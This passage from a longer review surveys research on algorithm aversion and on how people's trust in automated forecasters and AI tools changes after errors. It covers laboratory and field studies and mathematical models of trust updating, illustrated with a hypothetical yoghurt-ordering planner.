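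These studies make it doubtful that people generally penalise machines more than humans for mistakes. There is better evidence that people use a model less after seeing its results, particularly when the alternative is their own judgement. The studies that found no extra penalty compared reactions to a machine with reactions to another person, not with people's confidence in themselves. In Study 4 of the 2015 paper, however, people still turned away from the model in favour of a stranger. For the planner, the alternative to the software's forecast is usually her own.

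### Learning about your own ability

People may also rely less on an algorithm because they discover they are better at the task than they thought. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a graph of the past year. Some had help from a good algorithm, which missed by 4.9% on average, and others from a bad one, which missed by 18.4%. All of them read how accurate their algorithm was.

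Some students went straight to the main task. Others first made ten practice forecasts, then saw either their own results or both their own and the algorithm's. In one part of the main task, they had to choose between their forecast and the algorithm's for each share. In the other part, they could enter any number. The table gives the average weight on the algorithm's advice:

| Practice results seen | Good algorithm, choose one | Good algorithm, any number | Bad algorithm, choose one | Bad algorithm, any number |
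|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Own only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Own and algorithm's | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

When students had to choose one forecast, those who had seen only their own practice results relied less on the good algorithm than those with no practice (0.48 against 0.62), even though they had not seen it make a mistake. Their practice forecasts were off by about 8%, and they knew the algorithm was usually off by 4.9%, so they should have relied on it more. Tse and colleagues suggest that students without practice expected their own forecasts to be off by more than 8%. When students could enter any number, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

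Students in Osaka who also saw the good algorithm's individual errors relied on it no less than those who saw only their own. This is hard to explain if seeing a machine's mistakes puts people off. In Study 3b, on the other hand, use of the model did not drop among people who had seen only their own results. The Osaka students already knew the algorithm's average error, which may explain the difference, since they learned little from a single miss.

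Dietvorst and colleagues tested only models that were better than people, so in their studies any move away from the model was a mistake. For a worker with bad software, it isn't necessarily one. The Osaka students who had no practice gave the bad algorithm almost half the weight, and when they had to choose one forecast, this raised their average error from 8.2% to 10.3%. Those who had seen their own practice results gave it much less weight, and their error rose less, from 6.6% to 7.8%, though they too would have done better to ignore it.

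### Mistakes by generative AI

Most of the algorithms in these experiments produced forecasts that people could compare with a true value. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

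Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each one it drew correctly. For each diagram, the computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of one attempt at that failure rate |
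|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 0.9 × 50 = 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 0.7 × 50 = 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 0.5 × 50 = 25 cents |

People bid less after more failures, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of an attempt fell by 20. If anything, they reacted too little to the additional failures. Even when the tool had failed only once, they bid far less than an attempt was worth, perhaps because they disliked the gamble or doubted that they could write good instructions. The values in the table are only a rough guide, because the new diagrams may not have been equally easy for the tool.

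Generative AI can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, which researchers call a jagged frontier. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. They had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they may have missed a smaller effect.

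Failures on easy diagrams lowered what people said they expected AI to do for them slightly more than failures on harder ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five failures also bid less if the failures were on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found this difference in bids in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. If it holds, workers who know little about AI may be the most put off when it gets something simple wrong.

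The experiment had no human diagram-maker for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people judge generative AI more harshly than they would judge a person. The participants also only watched the failures, so none of them had to redo a failed diagram under a deadline.

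## Why might a machine's mistake cost it more than a person's?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might forgive a person's mistake more easily than a machine's. Some explanations attribute the difference to errors of reasoning, such as expecting too much of computers. Others treat it as a sensible inference, since a software fault may be more likely to recur than a colleague's slip. Most experiments that matched the errors of people and machines found no extra penalty for machines, so a good explanation should also account for when the penalty appears.

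### Expecting a machine to be perfect

If people expect machines to work perfectly, a machine's mistake will surprise them more than a person's. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students at first considered an automated decision aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. This exception fits the schema explanation, because someone who knows why an aid might fail no longer expects it to be perfect.

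Later work separated two beliefs that the schema had combined: that automation performs very well, and that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that the two were only weakly related, and that only the all-or-nothing belief predicted how far trust fell after an error. A planner who expects her software to be right in 95% of weeks may therefore lose less trust after a miss than one who thinks software is either working or broken. The all-or-nothing belief makes sense for a pocket calculator, which is faulty if it gets one sum wrong, but not for a sales forecast, because even the best one will sometimes miss.

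Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, found evidence against the explanation that people expect machines to be perfect. Participants in an online X-ray task had support, sometimes perfect and sometimes not, from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. If the explanation were right, they should have trusted the AI most and forgiven it least. Instead they trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and they forgave all three to the same degree.

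The psychologist Hillel Einhorn had proposed nearly the opposite explanation in 1986. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that he thought people accept that algorithms will err but believe humans can be perfect. The 2015 experiments fit this explanation a little better. Even people who had not seen the model's airline forecasts expected it to miss about 20 times in 50, so they may have been surprised by how often it missed, but not that it missed at all.

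### Failing at something easy

A mistake on an easy case may lead people to think the system can't do the task at all. In target-detection experiments from the 2000s, some participants had an automated aid that missed targets they could easily see themselves. Even on difficult trials, they trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more than participants whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

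Mistakes on easy cases are often a good way to judge a person. Suppose good forecasters miss 2% of ordinary weeks and 30% of promotion weeks, while bad forecasters miss 20% and 50%. A planner thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be good or bad. If the colleague misses an ordinary week, the chance that he is bad rises to 91% (20 / 22). If he misses a promotion week, it rises only to 63% (50 / 80). But this reasoning fails for a machine if the cases that are easy for people are not the ones that are easy for the machine.

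Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for a machine too. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the link was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's answers. When they saw it fail, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people.

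The same habit can produce too much trust, because success on a hard problem looks like proof of general ability. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result of each choice. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. With equal numbers of each type, 66% of the problems would be solved if the AI got them all, and 72% if it got only the hard ones and humans got the easy ones.

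Some participants saw an AI that had a name and answered in a human-like way, while others saw a plain "black box". After the 60 decisions, 34% of those who saw the human-like AI chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The best choice was made by 55% of the first group and 73% of the second. A human-like design may therefore encourage people to judge a machine as they would a person.

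Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Its answers sometimes miss the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one. The 905 participants, all parents or expecting a child, saw real answers that other parents had rated equally useless. Among those who saw understandable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to articles, and 3.3% later used it. Among those who saw strange mistakes, 39% asked for the chatbot link and 1.3% later used it. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so those who stayed away because of a strange mistake probably misjudged it.

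This explanation has better experimental support than the idea that people expect machines to be perfect, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Anthis and colleagues found no clear difference between people's bids for an AI diagram tool after it failed at easy tasks and after it failed at hard ones. They suggest that people can rely on a machine with strange weaknesses if they know what those weaknesses are, as they do with calculators, which are excellent at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

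### Mistakes that repeat

People may also think that a machine will keep making the same mistake. A colleague who forgets that the schools are closed will probably remember next time. Forecasting software with no information about school holidays will get every holiday wrong, in every branch that uses it, until someone changes it. People therefore have good reason to treat the software's mistake as more serious than the colleague's, even if both do the same harm this week.

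People may take this reasoning too far and apply it to unrelated systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference* that people generalised an AI's failure more broadly than a human's, across 13 studies of mistakes in public services with 3,724 participants. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. Generalising this way is reasonable if two offices run the same software, but one system's failure is much weaker evidence about a different system from another supplier.

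A related belief is that algorithms cannot learn. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 participants used an algorithm more when it was labeled as "learning". The belief seems to affect how much people use algorithms, though the label may also have made the algorithm sound more advanced. A stricter test would show people the same mistake made by a learning system and a non-learning one. If trust fell equally in both, the belief could not explain why a mistake reduces trust in a machine more than in a person.

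The belief is correct for some systems but not others. Some software improves as new data arrive, but a fixed formula does not. A planner who doesn't know which kind she is using can't tell whether correcting its errors will help.

### Hoping for a perfect answer

People may prefer human judgement because it seems to offer a better chance of being exactly right, even if it is worse on average. Dietvorst and Bharti tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants (*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, 2020). They found that people have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error", meaning each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one off by 10 and one off by 12.

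This can favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the planner's displeasure equals the square root of the error. The software is off by 4 crates every week, so her displeasure is always √4 = 2. A colleague is exactly right in half the weeks and off by 10 crates in the other half. The colleague's average error is 5 crates, which is worse than the software's, but the planner's average displeasure is (0 + √10) / 2 ≈ 1.6. She therefore prefers the colleague, even if the wholesaler loses money on every crate of error.

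Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or near-perfect forecast, though it was also more likely to be far off. Both models were algorithms, so a dislike of machines cannot explain the preference.

In other experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti varied how predictable the task was. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as the task became less predictable. More people then chose their own forecasts, including people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

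Preferring a forecaster who is occasionally perfect to one who is always slightly off can be reasonable, for example in a contest that pays only for an exact answer. It is a mistake when large errors are expensive, as they are for someone ordering fresh food. People may also believe that their own forecasts are more likely to be perfect, and that belief can be false, as it would have been in the 2015 airline task.

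This explanation cannot account for a penalty when a human and a machine make identical mistakes, because both then have the same record of near-perfect answers. It does fit the experiments that matched their errors and found no penalty.

People may also compare an algorithm with a goal when they should compare it with the alternative. In a study that Chicago Booth reports, participants who had learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. The planner would make this mistake if she rejected software with a 10% error because she wanted 5%, then went back to her own forecasts, which had a 15% error.

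### Judging the newcomer

In most comparisons, the human is the established choice and the algorithm is new. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) suggest that people judge a mistake more harshly when it comes from whichever option is new. They tested this in two studies with 1,199 US online workers.

In one study, 594 people read about a college whose established admissions method was either human officers or an algorithm. The method had been in use for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it. Participants then read about a test in which either the officer or the algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 former students who had not graduated. In the other study, 605 people read a similar story about a company that tests loudspeakers, where the human or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

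Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of the method, both from 1 to 6. The table gives the average of the two ratings and the share of people who still recommended the method for the future.

| Established method | Who made the mistake | Severity, admissions | Severity, loudspeakers | Recommended, admissions | Recommended, loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
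| Human | Algorithm | 5.01 | 5.36 | 11% | 6% |
| Human | Human | 4.23 | 4.68 | 55% | 48% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 4.91 | 5.16 | 19% | 31% |
| Algorithm | Human | 4.60 | 4.93 | 18% | 7% |

When the human was the established choice, people rated the algorithm's mistake as more severe than the human's, by 0.78 points in the admissions study and 0.68 in the loudspeaker study. Describing the algorithm as the established choice cut these gaps to 0.31 and 0.23. The recommendations changed much more, with the preference for the human disappearing in the admissions study and reversing in the loudspeaker study.

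Being new therefore seems to explain more than half of the extra harshness toward algorithms in these studies, but not all of it. People rated even an established algorithm slightly more harshly than a human newcomer who made the same mistake.

Some of the leniency towards the established method may be sensible. A method that most of an industry has used for ten years probably works reasonably well, and replacing it would be expensive. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reasoned this way. A stricter test would give people full performance records and the cost of switching. If they still judged the established method more leniently, that would be harder to defend.

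Participants also learned the test results of only one method, so they could not compare the two. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about which performs better. The lack of a comparison may help explain why Tariq and colleagues found a penalty for machines that made the same mistakes as people, when several advice experiments did not. Tariq's participants read about one failure and gave an opinion, while people in the advice experiments saw a series of forecasts and decided how far to follow each one.

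Some field evidence also suggests that people follow what is normal around them. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* names herding (copying what others do) and drivers' own experience as two important reasons why drivers ignored an algorithm's advice about where to go.

### Uneven lessons from feedback

Dietvorst and colleagues argued in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves. Lin, Kim and Tong looked for this pattern in 221,000 decisions about insulin doses in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* (2021) and found the opposite. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake and more after they made one themselves, and the increase was larger than the decrease. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, use of the algorithm would tend to rise.

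Lin and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment to find out why their result differed. People's reactions to feedback favoured humans, as in 2015, when they made a one-off decision, but favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. This may be because people who make a single choice for all future rounds can't revise it, while people who decide repeatedly can try the algorithm again later.

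The insulin result is strong evidence against the claim that people are always quicker to give up on machines. It comes from real decisions that affected the patients' own health, though patients may have chosen their own dose mainly in unusual situations, where mistakes are more likely. The planner orders every week, so the repeated setting is closer to her job.

People can also get uneven feedback because they never see some of the results. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker learns how well a machine performs only after choosing to act. If a doctor rejects a machine's recommendation to take a biopsy, there is no biopsy result to show whether the machine was right.

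The planner has a similar problem. If the software forecasts sales of 60 crates but she orders 40 and sells them all, she won't find out whether 60 would have sold. If she orders 60 and only 45 sell, she sees the 15 left over. She can remember every result accurately and still underestimate the software, because she sees its mistakes when she follows it but often can't tell when a forecast she ignored was right. Recording the days when the shelf was empty would help her more than advice to be open-minded.

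### Who gets the blame

Workers may avoid an algorithm because of what other people will think of them. A planner who follows her own judgement is doing what her employer hired her to do. If she follows software and its advice is wrong, her manager may ask why she didn't notice the problem. In experiments with loans, X-rays and a simulated chemical plant, people saw a human adviser as taking more responsibility for the advice than an AI. A worker who follows bad advice from a machine may therefore expect to bear more of the blame.

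*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) mathematically models a related worry, that following an algorithm makes a worker look unskilled. In the model, skilled workers have better information than the algorithm, so they should sometimes override it. Less skilled workers have worse information and should always follow it. But if they did, anyone who overrode the algorithm would look skilled, so some less skilled workers override it too. Their forecasts become less accurate, but their employer is more likely to think well of them. The problem grows as the algorithm becomes more uncertain.

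Everyone in this model reasons well. Each worker correctly predicts what the employer will infer, and this makes the employer's forecasts worse. The model applies even when the algorithm has made no mistake, so it explains overrides better than it explains a sudden loss of trust after a failure. As evidence, the paper cites research in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations.

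Blame cannot explain the 2015 results, because those participants had no manager and nobody's opinion of their skill depended on their choice. It may still matter a great deal at work, where people have managers. To test this, researchers could let some workers use an algorithm in private and tell others that their manager will see every override. If both groups overrode it equally often, that would be evidence against the blame explanation.

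### What should change as AI becomes ordinary

The newcomer explanation most clearly predicts that aversion will fade. Once AI has been the normal way to forecast sales for ten years, people should judge its mistakes more gently, and may even judge a human forecaster more harshly. The expectation of perfection should fade too, because people who use AI every day will see it make mistakes. If Lin and colleagues are right about repeated decisions, regular use should also make people's reactions to feedback more favourable to algorithms.

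The effect of easy errors should fade only if people learn where a system fails. In the data from Anthis and colleagues, people who rarely or never followed AI content bid about 9 cents less than regular followers after seeing five failures on easy diagrams, which suggests that familiarity helps. But a new version may have different weaknesses, which users might have to learn again. People will probably keep expecting a machine to repeat its mistakes for as long as it does repeat them.

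If Dietvorst and Bharti are right, aversion to algorithms will persist wherever outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best possible algorithm can give few perfect answers there. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might be less averse to machine learning, because they may believe that a system that improves will one day be near perfect.

Blame could make workers either more or less likely to follow software. Where following it is standard practice, a worker who overrides it may have more to explain if things go wrong. But workers who fear that following it makes them look replaceable may override it more as it improves.

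The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues found less reluctance towards AI in studies from 2020 onwards. This fits the explanations that predict reluctance will fade, but doesn't show which of them is right. Computer weather forecasts are a more useful case because they are long established and most people accept them even though they are often slightly wrong. That favours the newcomer explanation over the one based on hope for a perfect answer, though few people have their own weather forecast to prefer. The planner has her own sales forecast, so she may remain reluctant for longer.

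## How does trust change from one use to the next?

The planner gets new evidence about her software every week, when she finds out how much yoghurt sold. Her trust may rise slightly after a good forecast and fall after a bad one. To track these small changes, researchers ask people to rate a system after every use instead of once at the end of an experiment. They look for an equation that predicts each rating from what came before.

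### Trust in a juice plant

An early equation of this kind comes from an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992, two years before their work on trust and self-confidence. Operators ran the same simulated plant, which pasteurised orange juice with two pumps and a heater. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump developed faults on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a mild rise in trust while the pump was reliable and a large drop after each fault.

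Trust took time to recover. Lee reported in his thesis that the effects of faults in the plant, both brief and continuing, spread over several trials. An equation that looks only at the current trial can't produce this delay, and Lee and Moray's first attempt had that limitation. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write out the version with a memory:

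T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust after the current trial, and T(t−1) is trust after the previous one. φ₁ sets how much of the earlier trust carries over.
- P is the plant's performance, meaning its output divided by its input. A₁ is the weight of current performance, and φ₂ adjusts for performance on the previous trial.
- F records whether a fault occurred. A₂ is the effect of a fault on trust, so it is negative, and φ₃ adjusts for a fault on the previous trial.
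- a(t) is random variation that the other terms don't explain.

In an invented example, φ₁ is 0.6, A₁ is 0.04, A₂ is −2, and both φ₂ and φ₃ are zero. If the plant runs at 90% efficiency, trust settles at 9, because 0.6 × 9 + 0.04 × 90 = 9. A fault that doesn't affect output lowers trust to 7. If no more faults occur, trust rises to 7.8 on the next trial, then 8.3, then 8.6, so it is still below its old level three trials after a fault that lasted only one.

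The equation has separate terms for performance and faults because, when a pump fails, an operator can save the batch by hand. Output then stays high, but the operator still knows that the pump failed.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation adds past trust, performance and faults together with no reason given for doing so. The equation also requires a measure of output and a clear record of faults, which many jobs lack. Another weakness is that it lowers trust by the same number of points after a fault, whether the operator's trust was high or low.

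### Trust after each recommendation

Two faults per person are too few to show why some failures reduce trust more than others. Yang and colleagues therefore used a decision aid that failed more often. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they chose which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the participant. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

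| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong recommendations lowered trust about three times as much as correct ones raised it. When participants were right both before and after the recommendation, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2. When participants were wrong both times, the changes were 4.2 and 1.6 points.

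Trust also fell more after a wrong recommendation when it led to a wrong answer. It fell by 5.0 points when participants gave up a correct answer to follow the aid, and by 3.7 when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally bad in both cases. The difference may also arise because people probably give way on the trials when they trust the aid most, so their trust has further to fall. After right recommendations, the final result made no clear difference to the change in trust.

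A right recommendation from the aid raised people's trust by 1.9 points if it corrected their first answer, but by only 1.2 if that answer was already right. Wrong recommendations seemed to lower trust more when the person's first answer had been right (by 5.0 points, against 4.2 when it had been wrong), but this difference could be due to chance (p = .07). If the pattern holds at work, an experienced planner will gain trust in good software more slowly than a beginner, because it will correct her less often.

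The aid's overall reliability affected trust by changing how often the aid failed. It had no clear effect on how much trust changed after each success or failure. By the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. As a rough illustration, if each failure lowers trust by 4 points and each success raises it by 1.5, then 12 failures and 28 successes lower trust by 6 points, while 4 failures and 36 successes raise it by 38.

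*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) lists three regularities from earlier research, which Yang and colleagues call continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. Trust after one use depends strongly on trust before it, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust settles as a person keeps using the same system. The word "bias" suggests that people react too strongly to failures, which can't be judged without first working out how strongly they should react.

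### How far an unbiased learner would move

Suppose the planner's software has a fixed chance p of being right each week, but she doesn't know p. Her starting belief can be a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of p with height proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. She then believes as if she had already seen the software be right *a* times and wrong *b* times. Her best guess is p₀ = a / (a + b), and the strength of her belief is S = a + b, so a = S × p₀.

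She then sees some number of successes, c, and failures, f. If the weeks are independent, the probability of that record is proportional to pᶜ(1 − p)ᶠ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a belief with new evidence, tells her to multiply this by her starting curve. The result is another beta distribution, with a + c successes and b + f failures. Her new best guess is therefore

belief = (S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

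This is the Beta-Bernoulli model. Its name combines the beta distribution with the Bernoulli trial, an event that has two possible outcomes.

If the planner starts with p₀ = 0.8 and S = 10, she begins as if she remembered eight good weeks and two bad ones. One failure would lower her belief to 8 / 11 = 0.727, while one success would raise it to 9 / 11 = 0.818. The failure moves her belief by 7.3 percentage points and the success by only 1.8, although she counts both weeks equally.

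If a person's starting belief is p₀, the first failure lowers it by p₀ / (S + 1) and the first success raises it by (1 − p₀) / (S + 1). A failure therefore moves belief p₀ / (1 − p₀) times as far as a success. This ratio is 1 for a person who starts at 0.5, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9. For a person who starts below 0.5, a success moves belief more than a failure does.

A larger reaction to failure than to success does not by itself prove a bias, because someone who expects success learns more from a failure. Participants in the 2015 algorithm aversion experiments were in this position, since on average they had overestimated the model's performance.

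An unbiased learner could have produced results close to those of Yang and colleagues. In their study, failures moved trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as far as successes, as the Beta-Bernoulli model predicts for beliefs between 0.72 and 0.76. Participants' average trust was probably not far from that range. The match is only suggestive, because a trust rating isn't a probability. The model also predicts a smaller ratio where trust is lower, but Yang and colleagues found no clear difference between the three levels of reliability.

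A similar pattern appears whenever trust levels off, because its rises and falls must then cancel out. If a system is right four times for every failure, each failure must on average lower trust as much as four successes raise it, whatever the person is thinking.

The model also explains why trust settles. Suppose the planner uses the software for 40 more weeks, and it is right in 32 of them. Her belief is still 0.8, but it now rests on 50 weeks, real and imagined, instead of ten. One more failure lowers it by 0.8 / 51, or 1.6 percentage points, whereas the software's first failure would have lowered it by 7.3.

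### Whether failures count extra

A better test of bias is to give successes and failures separate weights and find the values that fit a person's ratings. Guo and Yang multiply each success by a weight wₛ and each failure by a weight w_f. If the weights are equal, the person treats successes and failures alike, and if w_f is larger, failures count more than successes.

They tested the model on data from 39 people who flew four simulated drones while looking for threats in their images. The threat detector was right 70% to 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. For most people, w_f was larger than w_s, which is better evidence of a real bias than the size of their reactions alone.

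If failures count extra, trust can settle below a system's reliability and stay there. For a system with reliability r, Guo and Yang show that trust settles at

r × wₛ / [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f]

If the automation succeeds 80% of the time (r = 0.8) and a failure weighs 2.5 times as much as a success, the person's trust settles at 0.8 / (0.8 + 2.5 × 0.2) = 0.62. More experience will not raise it to 0.8.

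The same weights could also reflect how people rate their trust rather than how they remember the system's record. A person may know that the detector is right 80% of the time but rate their trust at 62, perhaps because a missed threat would be serious. The fitted weights would then make it look as if the person overcounts failures, even though they remember the record correctly. To separate these explanations, researchers need to ask people both how often they expect the system to be right and how much they trust it.

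### A memory that fades

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each of 120 or 160 decisions, the students estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed during the experiment without warning.

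Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates, including a version of the Beta-Bernoulli model. For 83% of the students, one of the eight clearly fitted best. Among these students, the Beta-Bernoulli model fitted best for no more than 9% in any condition, and for only 4% in the condition where reliability stayed at 75% throughout, even though the model assumes constant reliability. Its main fault is that it gives old and new evidence equal weight, while people usually react most to what has just happened.

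The most successful model used a delta rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards the latest outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α is the learning rate. In this model, a person keeps two estimates, one slow and one fast. They report the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one. In one condition, the average settings were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. The table applies these to a person who starts at 80%:

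| Latest event | Beta-Bernoulli model, S = 10 | Two-speed delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
| Failure | 73% | 78% |
| Second failure | 67% | 34% |
| Success | 69% | 76% |

The two-speed learner almost ignores a single failure, loses most of their confidence after two in a row, and gets it back after one success. This can be sensible if the system may have changed. For example, two bad forecasts in a row might mean that someone has connected the planner's software to the wrong sales data, and last year's record would not help her find that out. However, these settings are averages, so few real students may have behaved exactly like this.

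Strickland and colleagues also found that many students seemed to learn very little. In one condition, reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for a while and then recovered. Among the students in that condition for whom one model clearly fit best, the best model for 47% was one in which belief stayed constant.

### Different types of people

An average can hide such differences, so some researchers sort people by how their trust changes over time. Guo and Yang found three types among their 39 participants. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the system's record roughly as Guo and Yang's model predicts, "oscillators" had wide swings in trust, and "disbelievers" trusted the system very little throughout. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues found the same types among people who made a series of linked decisions with a robot (*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making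 Task*, 2022).

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for the same three types of trust dynamics with less reliable automation. Their 130 participants searched drone pictures for threats over 100 trials, helped by a detector that was right in 62% to 70% of trials. Participants could follow its alerts without checking or check the pictures themselves. All three types appeared, and disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking.

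Disbelief in the detector was partly justified. In the 62% condition, 36 of its 44 danger alerts were false, but 54 of its 56 all-clear signals were right. A person who ignored the alerts and accepted the all-clears would have done well, but a single trust rating can't record different levels of trust in the two signals.

Knowing a worker's type in advance would be useful. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics before the experiment and found that the types differed on seven. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology, while oscillators were more extraverted and in a more positive mood. A decision tree using the seven characteristics classified 70% of participants correctly. With 28 comparisons, though, chance alone would produce one or two differences at the usual significance threshold, so some of the seven may not be real.

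Low expectations are the most convincing sign of a disbeliever, because Bhat and colleagues also found that disbelievers had them. This may be unsurprising, since someone who expects little of a machine already distrusts it, but it suggests that some of disbelievers' distrust exists before they use the machine.

The number of types is also uncertain. Chung and Yang describe two other studies that found only two types, labelled followers and preservers in one and confident and skeptical in the other. These studies used different tasks and included people's behaviour as well as their ratings. Chung and Yang used k-means clustering, which divides people into however many groups the researcher chooses, so it will produce types even if people differ only by degree.

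### Beliefs that do not move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (February 2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested the Beta-Bernoulli model with a simulated general-purpose AI assistant. 240 US adults did three tasks in random order, ten rounds each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

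The researchers needed the strength of each person's starting belief, S, to calculate what that person should have believed. Before each task, they asked people what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, the gap between these two beliefs is 1 / (S + 1). A person who says 82% and 73% has a gap of 9 points, which gives an S of about 10.

On average, people changed their belief in the right direction, but only about half as much as the model predicted from their own answers. For a predicted fall of 7.3 points, they would have lowered their belief by about 3.8. This is the opposite of the overreaction that the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests. It is still consistent with the evidence that failures have more effect than successes, because people can underreact to both and still react more to failures.

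In *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), the same researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, looked again at these 7,200 rounds and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. They measured how far beliefs moved as a fraction of the movement the model predicted, so a slope of 1 would mean beliefs moved as far as predicted. The slope was 0.494 across all reports and 0.949 among the reports that moved.

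The second figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, because it leaves out reports that didn't change, and not changing a report is one way to react too little. Suppose that, according to the model, 100 people should lower their beliefs by 10 points, but each privately lowers theirs by only 5. If they round their answers to the nearest 10, about half will report a fall of 10 and the rest will report no change. The slope will be 0.5 across all reports and 1 among those that changed, although everyone learned only half of what they should have.

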